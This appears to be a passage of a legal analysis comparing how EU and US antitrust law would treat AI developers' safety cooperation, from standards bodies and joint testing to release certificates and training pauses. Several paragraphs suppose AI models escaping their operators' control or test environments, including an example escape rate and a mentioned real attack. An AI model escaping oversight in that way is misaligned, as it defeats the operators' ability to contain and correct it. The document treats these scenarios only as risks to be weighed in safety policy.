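For about twenty years the Court of Justice also treated some rules as falling outside Article 101(1). *Wouters* (2002) concerned a Dutch bar association rule that stopped lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants. The rule limited the services that firms could offer, but the Court accepted that the bar could reasonably think the rule necessary for the proper practice of law. The rule therefore did not have to meet the four conditions of Article 101(3).

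In *Meca-Medina* (2006), the Court applied the same reasoning to two long-distance swimmers who had tested positive for a banned steroid. According to Wolters Kluwer's *EU Court of Justice Delineates the Scope of the Wouters Exception*, the Court refused to treat sporting rules as automatically immune, but it allowed sports bodies to justify them. Anti-doping rules exclude some athletes from competitions, but fair sport needs them. The rules must still be proportionate, and the swimmers lost because they hadn't shown that the steroid limit was too strict.

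A standards body could present a release test as a doping test for AI models, with a published limit and a penalty for exceeding it. Under the older reading of these cases, a rule that passed the proportionality test did not restrict competition at all, so nobody had to ask whether it was a restriction by object or by effect. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Changing the law without admitting it*, that reading is "no longer good law" after the Court's decisions in three sports cases on 21 December 2023.

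The best known of them concerned the Super League, a planned football competition that would have rivalled those of UEFA, the European football association. UEFA and FIFA, the world association, claimed the power to approve new competitions and to punish clubs and players who joined unapproved ones. *European Super League Company and the (New) Law of European Football* explains that Advocate General Rantos, an adviser to the Court, thought the associations restricted competition only by effect. He also thought they could rely on *Wouters* to justify refusing to approve the Super League, partly because the refusal protected competitions that teams enter through sporting results.

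The Court disagreed, holding that only paragraph 3, not the *Wouters* reasoning, can excuse restrictions by object. The approval rules were restrictions by object because the associations had no framework to ensure that their criteria were "transparent, objective, precise, non discriminatory and proportionate", as quoted by the Blog of the International Journal of Constitutional Law. The Court took a similar view of the skating union's rules and upheld the finding against the union.

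The founders of an AI standards body would approve models while selling their own, much as UEFA approved competitions while running its own. If the body could block a competitor's model at its discretion, it would be in much the same legal position as UEFA, even if its concern about safety were sincere. It could reduce the legal risk by publishing precise criteria in advance and applying them equally to its founders. A release test designed this way might be at most a restriction by effect, in which case the body could still try the *Wouters* defence. But the Court has mainly accepted this defence from professional and sporting bodies, and might not extend it to an association of technology companies.

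A pacing agreement is harder to defend. If a court regards it as a restriction by object, which seems likely for a general cap on training, the developers can rely only on the four conditions.

### Can avoided catastrophe count as a benefit?

Paragraph 3 doesn't mention safety or catastrophes, but developers seem to have enough grounds to argue that it covers the safety benefits of a pause, at least where the pause makes particular models safer. Critics of a pause would say that the paragraph is meant for economic gains, such as better or cheaper products, and that only lawmakers should trade competition against other public goals. But the Commission counted cleaner air as a benefit of the washing-machine agreement, and an AI disaster would also have economic costs. Developers could add that a model less likely to escape its operators' control is a better product.

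Proving the size of the benefit is harder. Suppose a six-month pause costs European users €2 billion because they have to wait for better models, and a catastrophe would cost them €1 trillion. The pause is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of the catastrophe by more than 0.2 percentage points (€2 billion divided by €1 trillion). Nobody can measure so small a change, so a developer's economist could defend an estimate of one percentage point and the plaintiff's economist could defend zero. The Commission's estimates for washing machines were rough too, but they were based on the known electricity use of existing machines.

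Developers would do better with a narrower claim. If tests showed that a model escapes its closed environment in 30 of 100 attempts, and that four months of work would reduce this to one, outsiders could check the benefit of a four-month pause for that model and similar ones. The developers would still need to estimate the harm an escape would cause, but the Hugging Face attack is at least one real example.

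The benefit must also reach consumers, who for this purpose are the people and businesses that use AI models in Europe. The pause would disadvantage them, but it is also meant to protect them, since they would be among the victims of a catastrophe. That makes the developers' case easier than one in which European shoppers pay more to protect a river on another continent. In the washing-machine decision, the Commission went further and accepted benefits to society as a whole, but it was more cautious in its later guidelines about benefits that mostly reach people other than the affected consumers.

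The developers would find indispensability harder to show. Opponents would point to embedded evaluators, joint testing and legislation as ways to make AI safer without a collective pause. Stijn Huijts, a competition lawyer at Geradin Partners, offers the developers a partial answer on legislation. As summarised by PYMNTS, he argues that the EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to evaluate them and report serious incidents, but generally leaves out internal research models and testing before a product reaches the market. An escape during testing could therefore fall outside the Act. Developers could argue that only an agreement would fill this gap in time, though a sceptical judge might reply that the gap is a reason to amend the Act.

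The rule against eliminating competition creates a dilemma for the developers. If every frontier developer joins the pause, they stop competing on capability, which is probably what their customers care about most. If several stay out, competition continues, but so does the dangerous work, which reduces the pause's benefit. The washing-machine makers faced less of this problem, because each inefficient machine they stopped selling reduced pollution a little whatever outsiders did. A short pause limited to one dangerous capability would again be easier to defend than a general cap, since members could still compete on everything else.

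Huijts similarly distinguishes cooperation on safety from coordination designed to limit output or protect established companies. He thinks coordination could breach Article 101 if it restricts innovation or puts new entrants at a disadvantage. He also thinks carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be possible, provided they don't stop other companies from entering the market or expanding. A group that includes the three largest developers would have to take that condition seriously even if it never discussed a pause.

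### Fines, void agreements and damages

The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year. It normally starts its calculation from the company's sales of the affected products in Europe. In the diesel case, the Commission took 16% of one year's sales, multiplied it by 5.27 because the infringement had lasted just over five years, and added another 16% of one year's sales to deter companies from joining cartels at all. Before reductions, each company's fine therefore came to almost exactly one year of the relevant sales.

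At the same rates, the fine for a one-year pause would be 32% of a developer's yearly European sales. A company with sales of €8 billion in Europe and €50 billion worldwide would be fined €2.56 billion, well under its limit of €5 billion. The Commission chooses the percentages case by case and might be lenient towards companies that had acted openly, or impose only a symbolic fine.

A standards body can also be fined. If its infringement concerns its members' business, the maximum fine depends on the combined turnover of the members active in the affected market, and members may have to contribute if the body can't pay. Setting up a separate organisation with a small budget would therefore give them little protection.

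A forbidden agreement is also automatically void, although the rest of a contract can survive if it makes sense without the illegal clauses. If an agreement to pause training were void and one developer secretly resumed, the others could not ask a court to enforce the agreement or its penalties, and would have to rely on publicity or trust.

Customers can sue for damages in national courts, where a Commission decision is binding proof that the infringement took place. EU law entitles them to full compensation for their losses, including lost profit and interest, but not to triple damages. A fine does not reduce what the companies owe them. As in the United States, customers would have to show what they lost because a better model arrived late.

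## What legal cover does EU law already offer?

EU law offers AI developers several kinds of legal cover, but the strongest kinds apply to the narrowest range of conduct. A company is safest when a law compels its conduct, and fairly safe when its research project meets the conditions of a block exemption. Most of an AI standards body's work would depend on guidelines that bind the European Commission but not the courts. These guidelines give considerable cover to open, voluntary standards but almost none to a pacing agreement.

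### Conduct that a law requires

Article 101 applies only to what companies do on their own initiative. The Court of Justice explained in *Ladbroke Racing* (1997) that companies do not infringe it if a national law requires them to restrict competition or leaves them no room to compete. If the law leaves them some room to compete, they can still infringe Article 101 through their own conduct.

In *Consorzio Industrie Fiammiferi* (2003), the Court distinguished between national laws that require companies to restrict competition and laws that merely encourage it. An Italian decree of 1923 had organised the country's match manufacturers into a consortium, which divided production among its members. The Italian competition authority investigated after a German manufacturer complained of trouble selling matches in Italy. The Court held that the authority must disregard a national law that required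 companies to infringe the EU treaty. The authority could not punish companies for having obeyed that law in the past, but it could punish them for conduct after its decision to disregard the law became final. If the law had only encouraged the conduct or made it easier, the authority could punish past conduct too, though it should take the law into account when setting the fine.

A parliament that wants AI developers to slow down can therefore protect them by setting the limit itself. A law telling the developers to agree on a limit would protect them less, because EU countries may neither require companies to make agreements that competition law forbids nor give them the power to regulate their own market. A self-regulatory organisation could run into this problem if no public authority had the final say over its rules.

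### The AI Act's code of practice and standards

In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that sets out one way for developers to meet their safety duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta was free to refuse, and did, because companies can also show that they comply with the Act by other means. The code therefore encourages certain conduct but does not compel it.

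Signing the code therefore does not protect companies that coordinate beyond it. If Anthropic holds back a new model because it exceeds the level of risk Anthropic set for itself under the code, it is carrying out its own commitment. But the code does not require Anthropic and OpenAI to agree that neither will release a model until both have passed their tests. If they made such an agreement, the Commission might at most reduce their fine because of the code, just as the Italian law could reduce the match manufacturers' fine.

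The AI Act can even weaken the case for an agreement. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023), companies cannot claim that an agreement is indispensable for meeting a duty that the law places on each of them separately. They can if they aim for a substantially higher standard than the law sets, or if they can reach the law's goal sooner or more cheaply together and the law allows this. The guidance concerns sustainability agreements, but the reasoning suits AI just as well. That reasoning would help justify a joint standard for testing models inside the laboratory, where Huijts sees a gap in the Act.

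Developers can also rely on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act, but again it can choose another way to comply. The standards bodies have no general immunity from competition law either. The European Commission says it applies to them whenever they act as undertakings or associations of undertakings.

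Only three bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, currently have this official role. The Commission has proposed a reform that would let it send some requests to other organisations, according to Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026). The reform is also meant to cut the average time for drawing up and complying with a standard from six years to four, which would still be slow for AI. If the European Parliament and the member states approve the reform, a global AI body might write standards at the Commission's request. The body would then have a public mandate for the text of the standard, but not for a promise among its members to release only models that meet the standard.

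### Joint research

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1066* (2023) is a block exemption for research and development. An agreement within its terms automatically satisfies Article 101(3), so no court has to weigh its benefits. The exemption applies until 30 June 2035, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The new horizontal guidelines* (2023). Because it covers technical testing as well as research, developers that test one another's models for dangerous capabilities could in principle use it.

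The main obstacle to using the research exemption is its limit on market share. Competitors qualify only if, when they sign the agreement, they together hold no more than 25% of the markets for the products or technologies that their research could improve or replace. The exemption then lasts as long as the research does and, if the partners exploit the results together, for seven years after the first sale. After that it continues only while their share stays within the limit, with a two-year grace period if the share rises above it. ICLE wants the American agencies to adopt a similar grace period. Two small developers could qualify, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would very probably exceed 25% if they researched ways to make models harder to misuse, because they would be improving products they already sell.

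The regulation is less strict for products that do not exist yet. If the research would not improve or replace anything on the market, the partners do not count as competitors for this purpose and the 25% limit does not apply, however large they are. A new system for tracing escaped AI agents across many companies' networks might fit this description. However, the Commission can withdraw the exemption from a project that substantially restricts competition in innovation, and it would have good reason to look closely at a joint project of the three leading developers.

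The whole agreement loses its exemption if it contains certain terms. The partners may not fix the prices they charge customers or, with some exceptions, limit what they produce or sell. They may promise not to do separate research in the same field during the project, but the promise may not cover unrelated fields or continue after the project ends.

The market-share limit would prevent the leading companies from using these rules to pause development by combining all their work on larger models in a single project and running it slowly. Any promise by developers to hold back models they had already finished would be a forbidden limit on sales.

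All partners must also have full access to the final results. Safety researchers would normally welcome this, but it is a problem if the result is a reliable way to break into computer networks. A project that fails any of these conditions isn't necessarily illegal, but its members have to assess it individually, like other agreements.

### The Commission's unused power

The Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, but it can still declare that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement. This power comes from Article 10 of Regulation 1/2003, the law on how authorities enforce EU competition rules, and covers agreements that do not restrict competition or that meet the four conditions of Article 101(3). National courts and competition authorities could not then contradict the declaration, so it would protect the companies from damages claims across the EU. The Commission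 has never used this power.

EU legislators intended this type of Commission decision for new kinds of agreement that the courts had not yet considered, which describes cooperation on AI safety well. A decision could make a joint testing programme much more legally secure. But companies cannot demand one. The Commission acts on its own initiative, when the EU's public interest requires it, and rivals could challenge the result in the EU courts. The Commission also has no power to excuse an agreement that fails the legal test, such as a general cap on training whose members could not prove its benefits.

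The Commission is preparing to revise Regulation 1/2003 and began a public consultation in July 2025. Noerr's *Reform of Regulation 1/2003* (2026) counts 73 respondents, including companies, law firms and associations. According to MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025), the Commission planned to publish its proposal between July and September 2026 and expected member states to agree on the text in 2027 or later. The proposal seems to be late, since the National Law Review's *Brussels Regulatory Brief* (2026) does not list it among the competition news of September and October. Even if the reform makes declarations under Article 10 easier to obtain, it will probably come too late for a standards body that opens in early 2027.

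### What the guidelines allow a standards body to do

For most of its work, a standards body would have to rely on the Commission's 2023 guidelines. The Commission cannot depart from them without good reason, but courts and national competition authorities may disagree with them. According to the European Commission, a standard generally does not restrict competition if it meets four conditions:

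- All competitors in the affected markets can take part in choosing the standard, and the body allocates votes by objective rules.
- The procedure is transparent, so that interested parties can follow planned, current and finished work.
- Nobody has an obligation to comply with the standard.
- Everyone has effective access to the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, including any patents needed to apply it.

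If a standard misses one of these conditions, the Commission does not presume that it is illegal, but the companies then have to analyse its effects themselves.

Having only three founders does not necessarily put the planned Standards Authority in breach of EU competition law. The Commission accepts that a small group may work alone for a limited time to make quick progress, for example at the start, as long as all competitors can take part at the major milestones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could therefore draft an incident reporting form by themselves, then let their competitors change it before adopting it.

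The Commission's 1986 decision on X/Open, a group of computer manufacturers, suggests that permanently closed membership is riskier. The Commission held that the group's limits on membership restricted competition. Even if the group published its standards, outsiders could not influence them and missed the technical understanding that members gained while developing them. Members could also start using a standard before the group adopted it. The Commission still granted an exemption, and it considered the group's willingness to publish its results as quickly as possible essential to that decision.

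The members' freedom to ignore a standard matters most when they want to enforce it. In a case about an early video recorder system, Philips and other manufacturers had agreed to make and distribute only equipment that conformed to it. The Commission objected that this excluded other and perhaps better systems. The manufacturers could have kept their cassettes compatible with a narrower promise to follow the standard whenever they made equipment of that type. AI developers could similarly promise to put a certificate only on models that have passed a test, while remaining free to sell models without one.

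The European Commission also treats it as a restriction by object when manufacturers set a standard and then press other companies not to sell products that don't meet it. The three founders would risk the same treatment if they jointly urged cloud providers to stop offering uncertified models.

The Commission is also wary of giving one body the exclusive right to test compliance, though it accepts this for a limited period if, for instance, the tester needs to recover large start-up costs. The reported plan to certify outside auditors would mostly avoid this problem if developers could choose among several of them.

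### Does AI safety count as sustainability?

Developers might prefer the guidelines' chapter on sustainability, which lets members bind themselves to follow a standard. According to the European Commission, a sustainability standard is unlikely to have appreciable negative effects on competition if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The procedure is transparent, and all interested competitors can take part.
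2. The standard imposes no direct or indirect obligation on companies that do not want to join.
3. Members remain free to apply higher standards than the agreed one.
4. Members exchange no commercially sensitive information beyond what the standard objectively requires.
5. Everyone has effective and equal access to the standard and its label, including companies that want to adopt it later.
6. Either the standard causes no significant increase in price or reduction in quality, or the members together hold no more than 20% of any affected market.

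The Commission calls this a "soft safe harbour". It and the national authorities can still intervene if a standard turns out to harm competition.

The guidelines do not settle whether AI safety counts as sustainable development, which they describe as society's ability to use today's resources without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs. Their examples include upholding human rights and fostering resilient infrastructure as well as cutting emissions, and the Commission notes that the list is incomplete. A standard to stop AI models from disabling power grids fits this wording well, and one meant to prevent human extinction arguably does more for future generations than a packaging standard does.

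However, the chapter grew out of the EU's environmental policy, and almost any product rule could qualify if a promise of a better future were enough. A court would probably accept protecting infrastructure more readily than preventing a loss of control over AI, because the Commission includes infrastructure among its examples.

Even if AI safety qualifies, the founders will almost certainly exceed the 20% limit, so they would have to show that their standard does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality. A standard that requires a week-long test costing little compared with training the model should meet this condition. One that requires a filter that makes models refuse many harmless questions might not, because customers would get a worse product.

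A pacing agreement doesn't qualify for this safe harbour, because the Commission excludes agreements that limit members' output of the products concerned. Its members could instead argue, under the same chapter, that the agreement mainly pursues sustainability. If they can show this, and it raises reasonable doubt about whether the agreement is harmful by nature, the authorities have to examine its effects before they can condemn it. The Commission doesn't extend this treatment to agreements that use sustainability to disguise a limit on output or innovation.

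Developers who publicly announce a cap on training could argue that they are not disguising anything, but this would probably not help them, just as good intentions did not help the Irish beef processors.

The guidelines offer one legal route to pacing, but it requires a treaty between governments. Companies may agree to comply with precise requirements in a binding international treaty, even if a country that signed it does not fully enforce them. The European Commission's examples are bans on child labour, logging certain tropical wood and using certain pollutants. If governments agreed a treaty capping the computing power of training runs, a promise between developers to respect the cap should fall outside Article 101. No such treaty exists, and one that merely called for safe AI would not be precise enough.

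### What members can tell one another

In Europe too, members of a standards body must not share launch dates or other commercial plans, whether directly or through the body. For example, OpenAI might give the body its release schedule, which the body then passes to Google. Under the rules summarised by the European Commission, OpenAI is liable if it agreed to the transfer or knowingly accepted the risk of it. Google is liable if it requested or accepted the schedule and acted on it. The authorities may presume that Google acted on the schedule unless Google publicly distances itself from the exchange or reports it. The body is also liable if it knew about the companies' anticompetitive aims and intended to help.

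Similar rules apply to public announcements, which can also form part of a concerted practice. This is a risk for executives who discuss slowing down in essays and posts. If a developer announces that it will delay a model until spring, and a rival has asked for such an announcement, the authorities may presume that the rival takes it into account. The rival would be safer if it said publicly that it would decide for itself, but that would also weaken the pause.

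### Guidance letters

Under a 2022 notice, a developer that is still unsure can ask the Commission for an informal guidance letter on "novel or unresolved" questions of EU competition law. The Commission has issued few such letters. It issued none until 2020, when it wrote two about cooperation in health care during the pandemic, according to A&L Goodbody's *A turning point for sustainability cooperation under competition law*. It issued the first two under the new notice on 9 July 2025, nearly three years after the notice, according to Arnold & Porter's *First Informal Guidance Letters on Sustainability-Related Agreements* (2025).

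In one of the 2025 letters, the Commission answered APM Terminals, a port operator in the Maersk shipping group. According to Crowell & Moring's *The European Commission issues competition guidance in the transport sector* (2025), the company had asked about an agreement to reduce carbon dioxide emissions in European ports. CDE Almería, which reproduces the Commission's account, says the agreement included technical specifications for electric container-handling equipment, so that ports could replace diesel equipment sooner.

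The other letter concerned a group through which BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and ThyssenKrupp could jointly negotiate patent licences, according to Linklaters. The Commission saw no infringement of Article 101 if the group met certain conditions. ICLE reports that a senior American official called the Commission's support "unfortunate" and warned that similar arrangements would probably be illegal per se in the United States.

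The Commission's guidance letters are not binding and give no immunity, according to Paul Hastings' *Is coordination between competitors sustainable under EU antitrust law*. They could still help AI developers work out whether the sustainability chapter covers them, since the Commission has committed to advising on new questions about individual sustainability agreements. A favourable letter would give members some confidence that they could bind themselves to a minimum safety test.

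The port letter also gives AI developers a precedent for writing technical specifications together. It would be less useful to developers who want to pause, because the port agreement was meant to bring a better technology into use sooner.

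## How would the same safety agreement fare in the US and in the EU?

In a hypothetical example, five developers that together account for 80% of paid use of AI models in both the United States and Europe set up a standards body called the Bureau. Each founder has one vote on the board. Other developers may join and comment on drafts but cannot vote for the first two years. The Bureau employs its own testers, and no government supervises it. The real plan is similar in that respect, since Altman reportedly told OpenAI employees that a standards body would have to start without the US government in the lead, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*.

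The Bureau runs five programmes:

- *Incident reports.* A member whose model escapes its test environment tells the Bureau within three days, and the Bureau sends a technical account to every developer that wants one.
- *Joint testing.* Members test one another's unreleased models for the ability to break into computer networks. They keep each model off the market for the three weeks this takes.
- *A voluntary standard.* The Bureau publishes the test, and any developer may run it, advertise the result or ignore it.
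- *A release certificate.* Members promise to release only models that the Bureau has certified. They also agree that the founder that rents out computing power will refuse to run anyone's uncertified models.
- *A pause.* For six months, no member trains a model with more than a fixed amount of computing power.

The table shows how each programme would probably fare. No court has judged any of them.

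| Programme | Law | Likely test | Strongest attack | Best defence | Available cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | US | Rule of reason | Reports reveal what unreleased models can do and when they will go on sale | Reports contain only technical facts, and each developer decides alone how to respond | 2015 Act for cyber threats; 2014 statement |
| | EU | Effects, or restriction by object if members share commercial plans | Sharing a launch date is a concerted practice | As in the US | 2023 guidelines |
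| Joint testing | US | Rule of reason | A public tester could do the job without any delay to sales | No developer would hand over an unreleased model without protection | Research statute for the tests, but not for the three-week delay |
| | EU | Probably effects | Companies with 80% of the market learn about one another's next products | The four conditions of Article 101(3) | Guidelines; the founders are too large for the research exemption |
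| Voluntary standard | US | Rule of reason | The founders designed the test around their own models | Objective criteria, a balanced vote and a right of appeal | 2004 amendments, for the Bureau but not its members |
| | EU | Usually no restriction if the procedure is open | Competitors have no vote | Anyone can take part, and nobody has to comply | 2023 guidelines, for the Bureau and its members |
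| Release certificate | US | Rule of reason, or per se if it looks like a boycott | Five companies decide whether a sixth can sell its product | Published criteria that independent testers apply equally to the founders | Review letter; section 708; immunity only if Congress adds a regulator |
| | EU | By object if the board has discretion or members put pressure on outsiders; otherwise effects | The founders approve their competitors' products | As in the US, plus the four conditions | Possibly the sustainability chapter, for the members' own promise |
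| Pause | US | Per se for a fixed cap | Competitors agreed to limit output | A joint investigation of a dangerous capability needs the pause | Section 708, arguably; a statute that requires the pause |
| | EU | By object | Competitors agreed to limit technical development | The four conditions, with a measured gain in safety | A law or precise treaty that requires the pause |

### Where the outcomes differ

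American law protects the sharing of incident reports more firmly than EU law does, but only for some dangers. While the 2015 Act is in force, a US court must dismiss a lawsuit over properly shared information about a cyber threat. EU law has no comparable exemption from Article 101. Neither gives such protection to a report that a model can help someone design a pathogen. The Banks–Schiff proposal would extend the American protection to biological threats, and Asianet Newsable reports that its sponsors have had it added to the annual defence bill.

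A careless incident report carries more legal risk in the EU than in the US. For example, a member reporting a model's escape might mention that the model goes on sale in March. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), the acting head of the Commission's competition department said in March 2026 that the Commission can pursue collusion through pricing software by proving a concerted practice or an exchange of information, without proving a formal agreement. The same rule would apply to disclosing a launch date. American plaintiffs could also sue over the exchange, but they would normally have to show under the rule of reason that it harmed competition.

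US law is more favourable than EU law to large companies that test models together. The American research statute guarantees them the rule of reason whatever their market share, whereas the European research exemption generally covers competitors only up to a 25% market share, far below the founders' 80%. The founders could still defend their tests in Europe, but they would have to analyse the effects on competition themselves.

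Under either law, the founders should expect to be asked why competitors need to see each other's models. They would have a better answer if the Bureau's own staff ran the tests and told the other members only what they needed to fix. According to aicentral, the US Commerce Department's testing institute has already completed more than 40 evaluations of frontier models, many before release.

The voluntary standard is easier to defend in Europe, at least for the companies that write it. The Commission's conditions apply to the agreement, so meeting them benefits both the Bureau and its members. The American statute protects the organisation but expressly excludes the participants. The Bureau's voting rule could disqualify it even from that protection, because the statute requires a balance of interests from the start. The Commission tolerates a small founding group for a limited time, but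 two years in which no one else can vote would be hard to justify.

Competitors have already objected to such arrangements. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, who wrote after Amodei's essay that the rules for AI "cannot be written by a small group of commercially aligned companies". Outsiders would find it harder to bring that complaint to court if they had a vote and a right of appeal.

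Even an open, voluntary standard could break competition law if its members also agree on prices. Felstead gives the example of two developers that agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price. Even if they wanted the money for safety research, American courts would treat the agreement as price fixing, and the Commission would treat it as a restriction by object. The Bureau can charge for its tests, but each member must decide alone whether to pass the cost on to customers.

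The release certificate contains two promises that European law would probably treat differently. Members might be able to bind themselves to a minimum safety test for their own models under the sustainability chapter, if AI safety counts as sustainability. But the Commission is likely to treat refusing computing power to outsiders as a restriction by object, because it puts pressure on companies that never agreed to the standard. The founders could therefore improve their position by dropping the refusal and keeping the safety test. Dropping the refusal would also help in the US, since the arrangement would look less like a boycott, but there is no US guidance that competitors may bind themselves to a safety minimum.

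The six-month cap would probably be illegal under both laws, but a narrower pause could turn out differently. If members paused only models that had failed an escape test, and resumed once they had fixed the fault, an American judge would first have to decide whether this was a naked limit on output. If it was, the developers' safety evidence would not matter. Holland & Knight think that no safety justification, "however compelling", is likely to save such an agreement. A European court would have to consider the evidence even if it classified the pause as a restriction by object, because Article 101(3) applies to every kind of restriction.

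Developers might find it easier to defend an agreement to pause in the US than in the EU if the American court declines to apply the per se rule. Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff carries the first burden of proof. In the EU, if the pause restricts competition by object, the developers must themselves prove that it meets all four conditions for an exemption under Article 101(3).

### Which benefits count

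Suppose the Bureau's certificate requires models to refuse to help attack hospital computers. Subscribers pay a little more, and hospitals that have never bought an AI model are safer. In an American court, the members could argue that the certificate benefits competition because customers value safer models and can now identify them. But protecting hospitals that aren't customers would not by itself offset a harm to competition, since the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' appeal to public safety.

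The members could make a wider argument in Europe, where the Commission counted cleaner air as a benefit of the washing-machine agreement. They would still have to show that the users who pay for the requirement get a fair share of the benefit, but many of those users are also potential patients.

European officials seem to differ on how competition affects AI risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown*, reports that the Commission's president promised to bring AI developers together to discuss how public authorities could help them pace development. The day after that report appeared, the EU's antitrust chief said that competition reduces AI risk, according to Perlman (2026), in *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. If the Commission takes the antitrust chief's view, developers will struggle to convince it that a pause is indispensable. An invitation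 from the president would not exempt them from Article 101.

### Who decides, and how soon

The US lawsuit that followed Amodei's essay needed no government approval. Four subscribers filed it in a federal court in northern California six days after the essay appeared. They propose to represent a nationwide class of people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and argue that a slowdown would reduce the value of those subscriptions, according to the Associated Press.

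The plaintiffs object to an agreement among the companies themselves. Legal 500 notes that they do not deny that AI may be dangerous, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or a federal agency for regulation. The Bureau's pause would face the same objection, and the plaintiffs would have a signed document instead of a series of public posts.

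In Europe, the Bureau would more likely deal first with a public authority. The Commission can ask questions, set priorities and decide not to pursue a case. It can take a long time, as it did with the diesel carmakers, whom it fined in 2021 for cooperation that began in 2009. European customers can sue without waiting for the Commission, but they have a reason to wait, since they could use a Commission decision as proof of the infringement. The developers might therefore finish their pause long before they learn whether it was legal.

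The difference also affects whom the founders should consult. They would learn a good deal about their risk in Europe by talking to the Commission, though national authorities and courts could still disagree with it. In America, a sympathetic official could promise only that the agency would not sue. Officials have not promised even that, and Perlman reports that a senior American enforcer wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

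The Bureau's own rules can be challenged more directly in the EU, because Article 101 covers decisions by associations as well as agreements. If the Bureau's chief tester, a full-time employee, uses authority the members gave her to double the number of tests a model must pass, the Commission could challenge her rule as a decision of their association without proving that the members agreed on the new number. A US plaintiff would have to connect the rule to an agreement. That is easy for the release certificate, because the members promised in advance to obey the tester, but harder for the voluntary standard, which they can ignore.

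European lawyers can also check more of the Bureau's plans before it opens. They can compare its rules with the Commission's published conditions for standards and see that the voting rule is a problem. Legal 500 reports that in the third quarter of 2026 the Commission adopted guidance on when it is illegal for dominant companies to exclude competitors, which a founder should read before refusing anyone computing power. The American agencies have not yet replaced the collaboration guidelines they withdrew, although the public comment period closed in May 2026, according to aicentral. But the American statutes on research and standards bind the courts, whereas most of the European conditions come from guidelines that courts may reject.

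### What a six-month delay could cost

Suppose that 20 million American subscribers pay $20 a month and the Bureau's pause delays better models by six months. The subscribers pay $2.4 billion in that time. If the delay makes their subscriptions worth 5% less, they lose $120 million, and any one founder might have to pay the full treble damages of $360 million.

The EU caps fines at 10% of worldwide turnover, which is €5 billion for a member with a turnover of €50 billion. The actual fine would probably be much lower. At the rates from the diesel case, the fine for a six-month infringement would be 24% of one year's relevant European sales (half of 16% for the half-year, plus 16% for deterrence), or €720 million for a member with €3 billion in such sales.

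European customers could also claim compensation. If 12 million of them pay €20 a month and lose the same 5% for six months, they are owed €72 million plus interest. Courts would not triple that amount.

Damages in the US depend on what customers lost, so subscribers would recover nothing if the pause had cost them nothing, although the Justice Department could still sue to stop the agreement. The European Commission could impose the same fine even then, because it bases fines mainly on the company's sales and doesn't need to prove a loss to punish a restriction by object.

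These figures only illustrate scale, because the number of subscribers, the turnover and the 5% loss are all invented. Treble damages would be $72 million at a 1% loss and $1.44 billion at a 20% loss. Nobody has measured how much less a subscription is worth when a better model arrives six months late. The plaintiffs might also fail to prove any loss, as happened to the consumers who sued over Google's search agreements.

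The fourteenfold gap between $360 million and €5 billion does not measure the relative legal risk in the US and Europe. The American figure is an assumed award against the whole group, and it leaves out business customers, who may spend far more than subscribers do. The European figure is the legal maximum for one member. For a company like Google, that maximum includes a tenth of its revenue from advertising and other businesses that a pause in AI training might hardly affect. Neither figure accounts for the possibility that nobody sues or that the developers win.

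### Who would dispute the table

Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, would probably find the table too cautious about incident reports and joint testing. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes him as saying that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". Miller similarly argues that the companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. But Kanter also says AI companies do not need to coordinate to deliver safe products. If he is right, even the best defence of a pause would fail.

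American specialists disagree about the voluntary standard too. One who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought that a standards organisation might deal with safety concerns effectively under existing law. Another replied that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. A third wanted an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination, presumably including a voluntary standard. The assessment in the table is closest to the first view, provided that outsiders get a real vote.

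Others would find the table too harsh on the pause. If David Lawrence is right that preventing a catastrophe increases output, a court should use the rule of reason even for a fairly broad agreement. Felstead asks in a footnote whether the independent auditor who tells developers when to pause could qualify as a standards organisation, which would give it a statutory right to the rule of reason. This might protect the auditor, but the statute would still not cover the developers, and a plaintiff would attack their promises to stop.

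The most systematic earlier study of EU law, *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021), examines fourteen forms of cooperation among AI developers and proposes ways to reduce their tensions with competition law. It appeared before the Commission's 2023 guidelines and the sports judgments of December 2023, so some of its conclusions may need updating. Its general approach still suits the Bureau, which could lower its risk in Europe considerably by giving outsiders a vote, removing launch dates from incident reports and dropping the refusal to supply computing power. These changes would do little to reduce the risk from the six-month cap, because the cap's whole purpose is to limit development.

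## Can one country's exemption protect a worldwide agreement?

An exemption changes only the law of the country that grants it, but developers sell the same AI models in dozens of countries. If Congress exempted a six-month pause, American customers could no longer sue over it, but the European Commission and authorities in other countries where the developers sell could still fine them. One country's law can sometimes protect companies from another's, but usually only if it requires the conduct that the other country forbids.

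### How far American and European law reach

American courts apply the Sherman Act to conduct abroad if the companies intended it to affect the United States and it substantially did. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), London reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, had allegedly conspired with American insurers to restrict cover for the American market until standard policies contained the terms they wanted. *Animal Sci. Prods. v. Hebei Welcome Pharma. Co. Ltd* (Second Circuit, 2021) recounts that the British government supported the reinsurers because Parliament regulated their market and their conduct was consistent with British law. The Supreme Court still applied American law because British law allowed the conduct but didn't require it, so the reinsurers could have obeyed both countries' laws.

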